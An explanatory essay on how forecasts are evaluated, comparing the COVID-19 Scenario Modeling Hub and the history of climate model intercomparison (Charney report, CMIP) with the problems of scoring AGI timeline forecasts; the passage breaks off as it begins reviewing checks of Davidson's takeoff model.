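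The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, asked teams to model the same scenarios. In most rounds, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread, and set a low and a high value for each, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. They did not estimate how likely each scenario was, but they gave probabilities for the outcomes within it. That makes the projections easier to score than the three scenarios the Bank of England published in April 2026.

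A projection can fail because the scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* describes how researchers tried to separate these causes. They first checked whether the actual value of each factor had fallen between the low and high assumptions. It did for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. But unanticipated variants disrupted 7 of the 14 published rounds, typically about four months in. The organisers cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had appeared.

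To judge the models, the researchers excluded every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, 79 of 400 in total, and for the remaining weeks kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the projections. In these, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 41% for a typical single team. The projections were therefore overconfident even when their assumptions were close to reality, but combining teams removed much of the overconfidence. The ensemble's error was also 39–58% lower than that of a model that assumed no change.

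This method favours the modellers because they don't have to predict variants, but someone has to choose the most realistic scenario afterwards. If the models were sound, the most realistic scenarios should have given the most accurate projections, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the other 18, errors in the assumptions and in the model may have cancelled each other out.

The organisers learned from the variants, so later rounds included a scenario in which a new variant escaped existing immunity. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes a further round in June 2023, with six scenarios and projections two years ahead.

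### The hubs in 2026

More countries have adopted the hub model since the pandemic. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, combines forecasts of respiratory illness for 26 countries (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2025). Australia and New Zealand share a hub. The United States also has one for RSV, a common respiratory virus, and researchers are developing another for individual cities. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* presents free software that would let organisers set up a new hub quickly, and argues that the COVID-19 hub could have started even earlier with it.

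Many health departments had little modelling expertise when COVID-19 arrived and had to improvise partnerships with universities, according to *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*. The CDC has since set up a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and a national network of modelling groups called Insight Net. FluSight, the CDC's flu forecasting project, was still publishing forecasts on 27 May 2026, according to the agency's *flu forecasting* (2026). The CDC also checks its longer-range predictions against what happened. In the winter of 2025–26, the overall peak in respiratory illness fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected, according to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

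These exercises depend on government data and staff. When a federal requirement for hospitals to report flu admissions lapsed on 1 May 2024, Frutos and colleagues had to leave later weeks out of their scores. FluSight submissions also paused for a week in January 2025. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the CDC was struggling to hire, more than a year after it cut 30% of its workforce. In a staff survey covered in CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts*, 99% of respondents said staff cuts and a lack of leadership had left the agency unprepared for a pandemic or similar emergency, though unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026* reports that the NIH, which has funded some of the hub organisers, awarded 7,400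 fewer grants that year than the year before.

None of these figures measures how much money forecasting itself has lost. The administration has again proposed deep cuts to health agencies in its 2027 budget. Congress rejected a similar proposal the previous year, and Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expects it to do so again.

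## How did climate modelling grow from a few groups to dozens?

Climate modellers forecast a single case, the warming of one planet over many decades, so they can't score a projection the next day as weather forecasters do. Sarma and colleagues named early climate projection, which also began with very few models, as one of the closest matches to AGI forecasting.

In July 1979, nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The White House had asked for the advice, and the meteorologist Jule Charney chaired the panel. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, now known as the Charney report, estimated a warming of about 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

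### Five runs from two groups

The panel relied mainly on five simulations. Syukuro Manabe's group at a US government laboratory in Princeton ran three, and James Hansen's group at NASA ran two. Only one of the five simulations had appeared in a journal.

| Simulation | Area covered | Could clouds change? | Warming for doubled CO₂ | How the panel learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Part of one hemisphere | No | About 3 °C | Journal article |
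| Manabe 2 | Part of one hemisphere | Yes | About 3 °C | Unpublished manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | Whole globe | No | About 2 °C | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | Whole globe | Yes | 3.5 °C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | Whole globe | Yes | 3.9 °C | Personal communication |

The panel judged that Manabe's models probably understated some of the feedbacks that amplify warming and that Hansen's overstated them. It therefore took 2 °C from Manabe's runs as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound. To allow for other errors, it subtracted 0.5 °C from the lower bound and added 1 °C to the upper, where high clouds made the answer less certain. The panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses". *Charney's Puzzle* (Hansen, 2024) reports that Charney later said the range had at least a 50% chance of containing the true value.

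Hansen recalls that Charney was happy the two groups' models disagreed, because comparing them showed how assumptions about physical processes affected the results. One process was convection, in which warm, moist air rises and forms tall clouds. Manabe's models moved heat and moisture upwards only where the air was both saturated and unstable, so too little reached high altitudes. Hansen's models let clouds rise without mixing with the air around them, so the clouds rose too high. When Hansen's group put Manabe's method into one of their own models, much less water vapour and cloud reached the upper atmosphere.

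Snow and ice also extended too far towards the equator in Hansen's first run, so the simulated planet had too much reflective surface to lose as it warmed. In two of Manabe's runs, they did not extend far enough. If the panel had seen only one group's results, it would have had much less reason to look for these problems.

The comparison left part of the difference between the models unexplained until Hansen's group measured the feedbacks in their own model three years later. By Hansen's account, doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks. Water vapour and melting ice raised this to 2.0 °C in Manabe's global model and 2.4 °C in Hansen's. Most of the remaining gap between the two models' estimates came from clouds, which Manabe's global model held fixed.

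The panel also had a check that did not depend on the large models:

warming = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔQ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Without feedbacks, λ is also about 4, which gives 1 °C of warming. Water vapour roughly halves λ, and melting snow and ice reduce it further. The panel estimated λ at 1.7 ± 0.8, which gives 1.6 to 4.5 °C. Bony, Stevens and colleagues (2011) suggest in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* that the panel's findings lasted because the panel could defend its range with simple physics.

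Another group's result shows why comparing only the final answers is risky. JASON, a panel of physicists who usually advised on defence, had built a simpler climate model that gave a warming of 2–3 °C. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), climate scientists outside the group thought the model was too simple. JASON's answer was well inside the Charney panel's range, but the panel found that JASON had overestimated ΔQ by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so something else in the calculation must have offset the error.

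### From two groups to 49

NASA soon agreed to fund Hansen's research on carbon dioxide and clouds, starting with $100,000 for each. He thinks Charney's approval may have helped. Larger comparisons followed during the 1980s. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, describes an early one that tested only the radiation code. Under clear skies, the infrared results differed by 30–70 watts per square metre, many times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

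In the late 1980s, modellers applied the same change in sea temperature to 19 versions of atmospheric models and found that clouds were the main reason the models disagreed about warming. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed in 1990. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), for models that simulate the ocean and atmosphere together, began in 1995.

| Exercise | Planning began | Participants | Standard experiments |
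|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1989 | 31 groups by 1995 | 1 |
| CMIP1 and CMIP2 | 1995 and 1997 | 12 groups' full results in an extended second phase | 1, then 2 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | About a third as many models as CMIP6 | 12 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 26 groups | 37 |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 49 groups, about 130 models | 322 |

(The organisers skipped CMIP4 so that the numbers would match those of the reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC.)

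Most of the growth in atmospheric modelling had happened by 1995. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut write in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (2020) that AMIP's 31 groups were almost the entire atmospheric modelling community. AMIP could therefore draw on existing groups. Some of their models came from weather forecasting, where the first organised model comparisons took place in the 1970s. CMIP5 had fewer groups, probably because a coupled model takes far more work and computing power.

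The current round is CMIP7. *CMIP7 scientific objectives, experimental design, and organization*, in Geoscientific Model Development, was still being expanded with instructions for the round's experiments in October 2026.

### What made the results comparable

AMIP gave every group the same sunlight and carbon dioxide concentration, and the observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 1988. Differences between the results then had to come from the atmospheric models. Putting one interest-rate rule into every macroeconomic model follows the same idea. Fully standardising the inputs to coupled models took decades. In CMIP5, for instance, two leading American laboratories still used different records of volcanic eruptions and land use. In 2016, the organisers began coordinating the collection of input data for CMIP6.

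Every CMIP6 group had to run four standard experiments, which let modellers compare new models with old ones, and a simulation of 1850 to 2014. In the first experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years. In the second, it quadruples at once. The third is a control run that keeps conditions as they were before industrialisation, and the fourth is the original AMIP experiment. Other experiments were optional, and the organisers approved an additional set only if at least eight groups committed to running it.

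Shared file formats opened climate modelling to outsiders. From CMIP3 onwards, every group had to use the same variable names and file structure, and anyone could download the results. Users then found errors that the modellers had missed. One centre had to withdraw all its CMIP3 simulations because of a serious bug in its model.

The coordination also needed funding. In 1989 the US Department of Energy set up a permanent office at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to compare climate models and collect the results. It offered AMIP participants free supercomputer time, which gave many of them their first chance to simulate more than a single year. The department was still funding the work 34 years later, according to Durack (2023), in *CMIPnext*. A separate international project office opened in 2022.

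The IPCC, which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess climate research, became a regular user of the groups' results. In its 2007 report, four of the seven figures in the summary for policymakers used CMIP results. But the IPCC's deadlines put researchers under pressure during CMIP5, and the computing work displaced other research. In *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that modelling groups carry most of the burden while other scientists get credit for analysing the results. They therefore propose a smaller set of priority experiments for climate assessments in CMIP7.

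Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also argue that CMIP has favoured the most complex models over simpler ones and widened the gap between people who build models and people who use them. The shift away from simpler models seems a loss, because Charney's panel depended on them to understand the complex ones.

### Models with common ancestors

The 49 groups supply fewer than 49 independent models. An anonymous referee of *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* noted that the number of models had almost doubled between CMIP5 and CMIP6, but that "probably few (if any) models are new".

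In 2011 the climate scientists David Masson and Reto Knutti built a family tree of climate models from their results. They compared each pair of models' simulated maps of temperature and rainfall, then grouped the most similar models. Models from the same institution tended to be close together, as did models from different institutions that shared an atmospheric component. In 2013 Knutti, Masson and Andrew Gettelman extended the work to the new CMIP5 models. Most of these closely resembled their predecessors, and some groups had exchanged code and ideas.

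If analysts simply average all the models, a family with many members gets too much influence. In 2017 Knutti and other colleagues proposed a weight for each model *i*:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model *j*. The sum covers all the other models, and the two σ values set how strongly each distance counts. Suppose three models match observations equally well, but two are identical and the third is very different. The denominator is 2 for each of the identical models and 1 for the third, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. The method doesn't distinguish models that are similar because of copying from those that are similar because two groups separately reached the right answer, so analysts have to choose σ_S carefully to avoid penalising the latter.

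Analysts do not always correct for how closely models are related. In its 2021 report, for example, the IPCC weighted models by how well they agreed with observations, because some CMIP6 models warmed faster than other evidence suggested was plausible. Durack describes this as the first time an IPCC assessment had constrained its projections this way.

Weighting cannot remove an error that all the models share. Dunne and colleagues report that observed sea temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean are at the edge of or outside the CMIP6 models' range. The eastern Pacific has cooled slightly while the western Pacific has warmed, the opposite of the models' average pattern.

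### How old projections turned out

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three co-authors compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations.

Like the COVID-19 scenarios, these projections rested on assumptions that could prove wrong, here about how much greenhouse gas people would emit. To judge the climate models separately, Hausfather and his co-authors ran a second test, which compared warming with forcing, the change in the planet's heat balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences:

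implied warming for doubled CO₂ = F × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the change in forcing, and F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller projected 0.9 °C of warming from a forcing of 1.5, but the actual figures were 0.6 °C and 1.0. The projection was 50% too high, yet both pairs of numbers imply 2.2 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. The modeller understood the climate but misjudged emissions. (This figure measures warming while carbon dioxide is still rising, so it is lower than the eventual warming that Charney's panel estimated.)

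On the second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hansen's main projection from 1988 overestimated warming by roughly 50%, mostly because he expected too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons and similar gases.

This is a good record, especially for projections made before the warming was obvious. But it covers only the global average over a few decades, and models that project quite different long-term warming can pass this test. Bony and colleagues warn that the final outcome "will come too late" to help anyone choose between models.

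More models did not quickly narrow the Charney range either. In 2007, after nearly three decades, the IPCC's likely range was still 2 to 4.5 °C. It narrowed to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021, when the IPCC relied on evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates. Bjorn Stevens, a climate scientist who reviewed Durack and colleagues' history, says progress on climate sensitivity came from disregarding model output. He also thinks researchers had learned most of what they could from CMIP by CMIP3. Ben Santer, another reviewer, is more positive, arguing that having many models let researchers check whether the signs of human influence on the climate depended on any one model.

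### How far the parallel with AGI goes

Charney's panel got a good answer from two groups partly because it knew much of the physics. It was confident that its figure for the extra heating was accurate to within 25%, and researchers had tested the underlying calculations against laboratory measurements. AGI modellers have no such measurement of how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Climate modellers can also test their models against the climate of the twentieth century or an ice age, while AGI modellers can test theirs only against past AI progress.

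Climate modellers had more time, too. CMIP began 16 years after the Charney report, and Hausfather's evaluation came 25 years later. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, AGI modellers may have only a few years to build and compare rival models.

But AGI modellers could copy the panel's method now. If two models produce different dates, their builders can run both on the same inputs, swap one component and see how much of the gap disappears. This works best when the models have separate origins, as Manabe's and Hansen's did. Hausfather's second test could also help before AGI arrives. Even if a forecaster overestimated how fast computing power would grow, others could check whether AI improved as much as the model predicted for the computing power companies actually used.

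## Why can AGI forecasts not be calibrated the way weather forecasts are?

No single outcome can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Weather services and forecasting platforms can check their forecasts against outcomes on thousands of days or thousands of unrelated questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some high-stakes areas were consistently too high or too low.

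AGI forecasters have no set of cases comparable to the one weather forecasters have. Their forecasts are also hard to score because people disagree about what AGI is, AI progress keeps changing pace, the answer may come too late to be useful, and a forecast can affect the outcome.

### An event that happens at most once

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of many events that in fact happen 20% of the time. The number of independent cases someone would need to detect the error is

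n = [ z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the stated probability, 0.1, and p₁ is the true rate, 0.2. Setting z₁ to 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly faulting a well-calibrated forecaster at 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a bad one. The calculation is then

n = [ 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4 ]² / 0.1² = 0.689 / 0.01 ≈ 69

A local weather forecaster might give a 10% chance of rain on 69 days in a year or two, but AGI forecasters will have at most one case to check their forecasts against.

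Years without AGI don't help much to tell good forecasters from bad ones either. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 3%. The chance of ten years without AGI is 0.90¹⁰ = 0.35 according to the first and 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 according to the second. Ten such years therefore favour the 3% forecaster by a factor of 0.74 / 0.35, or about 2.1. Someone who initially trusted both equally should then be about 68% confident in the 3% forecaster. The factor would reach 20 only after 40 years without AGI. AGI arriving in the first year would favour the 10% forecaster by a factor of only 3.3.

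Forecasts that are further apart are easier to tell apart by their results. If AGI arrives before 2030, someone who gave that a 50% chance will have done 50 times better by the same measure than someone who gave it 1%. But many serious forecasters disagree by less than this.

Old predictions of AI cannot supply the missing track record. In a study published in 2015, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues quote their finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". These predictions were mostly informal and had vague targets, and nobody had kept track of them. The study is a good reason to distrust a date that an expert gives without reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts with stated inputs, which hardly existed then.

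### A target that people define differently

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, collected their answers about advanced AI. The superforecasters' medians varied enormously with the definition:

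| What the superforecasters had to predict | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| AI that can pass for human in a two-hour test and meets three other criteria | 50% chance by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change | 13% by 2070 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 |

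The last two answers come from a post-tournament survey that did not reward accuracy. In the same survey, the superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100, which is lower than the chance they had given it by 2070. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower, because it includes any such growth by 2070.

Small changes in a question's wording also change the forecasts. In Katja Grace's 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every occupation it was 2138. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had never thought the question through and formed an opinion on the spot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 follow-up survey, found that answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year given a probability or a probability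 given a year.

Forecasters can make the target more precise by listing criteria, as Metaculus does. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's list is both too strict and too loose. The list requires skill with robots, which an AI wouldn't need for most remote jobs. But it doesn't require the ability to work on long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do those jobs.

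Another way to resolve an AGI question is to appoint a judge, as the XPT did with Bostrom. This guarantees an answer, but forecasters are then predicting the judge's opinion. Forecasts that rely on another organisation's criteria can also become impossible to score if it drops them. Epoch AI reports that one survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion during 2025, but OpenAI dropped the category that April.

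Some AI researchers think that no definition will solve the problem, because AGI is not a single threshold. AI can write expert code while failing at simple physical reasoning. If its abilities stay this uneven, forecasters have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the many. Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at the level of a human expert" is still a coherent target, which AI reaches when it masters the last task. That is true, but AI might transform the economy decades before then. The reply is also weaker for definitions based on *most* economically valuable work, because forecasters then have to agree on how to measure and weigh different kinds of work.

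The unevenness also makes progress hard to interpret. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involve. They recommend tracking several abilities separately and stating exactly what each forecast is about, which seems right. The objection is strong against treating "the AGI date" as a single fact to be discovered, but weaker against forecasts of narrower milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's automated coder. Even that milestone depends on what an AI company would rather give up in a hypothetical choice, so people could still disagree about whether AI had reached it.

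### Progress that changes pace

Weather forecasters can learn from old errors because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. AI progress has no such fixed laws, but it might still be regular enough to forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the write-up of Grace's first survey, argued that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been impressively steady. It also noted that researchers expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so people could then see whose forecasts were reliable.

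Alexander later graded 32 of the milestones. The 2016 forecasts looked excellent, because six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, and only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. But when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same wording and mostly different researchers, nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached five others that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

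Anyone who trusted AI researchers' forecasts in 2022 because of their 2016 record would have been badly misled. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Alexander suspects that people partly answer with a reasonable-sounding number of years, such as "about six years away", whatever the current year is. That habit can produce good forecasts in one period and terrible ones in the next.

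The pace changed again in 2024, when AI began to improve faster. Todd recalls that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress continued at the faster rate, so his forecasts underestimated it.

AI's growing role in AI research could change the pace again. Lifland and colleagues based their estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic on an assessment by METR, which put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Like the economic relationships in Lucas's critique, trends from the years when people did the research may no longer hold.

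### An answer that may come too late

By September 2025, three years after the XPT, only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The next batch resolves in 2030. But in November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, before those questions resolve. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

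If they are right, the tournament's next results will come after the period those results were meant to help people understand. Otherwise there will be time to learn from the results, but nobody can know in advance which will happen. Governments and companies therefore have to make some decisions before they know which forecasters to trust.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AI forecast can influence AI progress, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Moore's law shows how a forecast can influence technological progress. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The American semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments plan research and investment around the same schedule. Moore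 said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the trend.

Moore's law is hard to score as a forecast because some of its accuracy came from people who expected it to hold and tried to make it true. Those expectations could not have sustained the trend if engineers had not found ways to make smaller components.

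AGI forecasts could change the outcome they predict. A prediction of AGI by 2030 might attract money and talent that bring AGI closer. It could also alarm governments into slowing development, and then it would look wrong even if AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2030. The CDC's Ebola projections posed the same difficulty. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that researchers' beliefs about timelines may also affect progress more directly, by influencing what they choose to work on.

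Some forecasters deal with this by stating conditions. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, give dates that apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. This makes the forecast clearer but harder to score, because if a slowdown happens, nobody will observe what would have happened without it. Nobody knows how strongly AGI forecasts affect AI progress.

### Quantities that do resolve

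AGI forecasters can test some of their beliefs before AGI exists. They can predict companies' computing use and spending, AI's benchmark scores and time horizon, and how much AI will speed up research, then check the results within months or years.

People have scored such forecasts since at least the late 2010s. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index ran from December 2018 to December 2019, with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. The average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions that had been resolved when the paper was written. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is an easy baseline to beat, so the forecasters' skill relative to it was 1 − 0.146/0.25 = 0.42. In a later Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computation and of AI publications,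 according to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published.

The XPT was more elaborate. Over four months, participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it measures agreement instead of accuracy, so a group whose members were all wrong in the same way would score very well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views in the discussions.

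Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates the 38 resolved questions. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
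| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individuals in both failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

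*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. For many questions, forecasters give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles, so the organisers can later check their uncertainty as well as their best guess. In the first three waves, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

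Todd, who is on the panel, compared some of its forecasts with events up to October 2026. With the panel's own published medians added, the results look like this:

| Quantity | Forecast from 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 (median expert) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution found by AI in September 2026 |
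| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The forecast in the last row is less wrong than it looks. The panel's organisers had told forecasters that the latest figure was 2%, but the researchers who produced it later revised their estimate for November 2024 to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% is on the revised basis, AI use at work grew more slowly than the forecasters expected. Most were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

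Company leaders came out best in Todd's comparison. He estimates that developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first checked in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and about 75% in a later update. Todd's ranking deserves some caution because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, he selected the comparisons himself, and company leaders' public remarks are vaguer than a panel's numerical forecasts.

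A group with more interest in AI did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI analyzed forecasts of AI's 2025 results from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, METR's research engineering tasks. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

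### Does short-range skill carry over to the AGI date?

Comparisons between groups offer some evidence that it does. In the XPT, AI experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the progress that occurred, and they also expected advanced AI sooner, in 2046 rather than 2060. Todd's ranking fits this pattern, since many of the company leaders at the top expected human-level AI before 2030. If the same beliefs about AI shape people's short-range and long-range forecasts, the groups that were less surprised deserve more weight on both.

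Comparisons between individual forecasters are less encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is only indirect evidence about AGI dates, because many of the questions were unrelated to AI and the long-term estimates concerned catastrophes. Epoch AI provides more direct evidence. It found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than the others, although they made more aggressive benchmark forecasts.

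Skill at forecasting other subjects does not always carry over to AI, even on short-range questions. Superforecasters earned their title mainly by forecasting political and economic events, yet they gave the four AI results in the XPT an average probability of just 9.7%. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved Metaculus questions, in which the platform's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by a smaller margin on the 56 AI questions than on questions in general.

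The group comparisons also come from a single period of rapid progress. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well, just as a forecaster who always predicts rain does well in a wet month. Adding more questions from the same period does not solve this. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of 0.2, then by the earlier formula for related models, however many questions are added, they are worth at most five independent ones (1/0.2), while the calibration test above needs 69. Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all rose because language models improved, so the correlation between their outcomes is probably higher than 0.2.

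Short-range results can still rule out some reasons for a long-range forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Anyone who expected AGI late in the century because they thought AI would need decades to solve such problems no longer has that reason.

The quantities closest to the milestone should be the most informative to forecast. A good forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research is better evidence of when AI could replace researchers than a good forecast of maths scores. The expert panel added questions on this subject in its fourth wave, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so a track record may develop.

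### Is a model with guessed inputs better than none?

Nobody can calibrate the date an AGI model produces, and several of the model's inputs are largely guesses, so sceptics doubt that such models add anything. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that people who start with different beliefs about such inputs may not be persuaded by the calculation. Readers who cannot check the equations may also take pages of numbers as a sign of rigour. Defenders of the models can answer with Epstein's argument that a forecast made without a model also rests on guesses, which are hidden.

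The XPT gives the defenders some support. When researchers put the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance that by 2070 someone could afford the computation for transformative AI. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required, and the direct question defined transformative AI by economic growth. Still, a gap this large shows that the superforecasters either rejected part of the model or had not worked out what their other beliefs implied. Hadshar warns against reading the model's output as the superforecasters' real view.

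The simple rules that did better than individual forecasters in the XPT are also evidence for explicit methods. But the rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

A model with guessed inputs is probably better than none for working out what a set of beliefs implies, as long as nobody treats its date as a measurement. Modellers can make the uncertainty clearer by giving a range of median dates when they have no good reason to prefer one input to another. For example, Kokotajlo's calculation from August 2026 required 4.25 doublings of AI's extra contribution to coding speed, and he assumed five months for each, which gave May 2028. If he could not tell from the evidence whether a doubling takes four months or eight, he should give a range of medians from January 2028 to June 2029.

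## What have checks of AGI timeline models found?

Nobody can score the date an AGI model predicts until AGI arrives, but people can already check the rest of the model. Since 2025 they have put newer data into old models, read the code, varied single parameters and compared near-term predictions with events. Nearly every check found a problem, but often didn't show whether the predicted date was too early or too late.

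### Newer data in Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox updated Tom Davidson's takeoff model with measurements that had not existed when Davidson built it. He changed two inputs.

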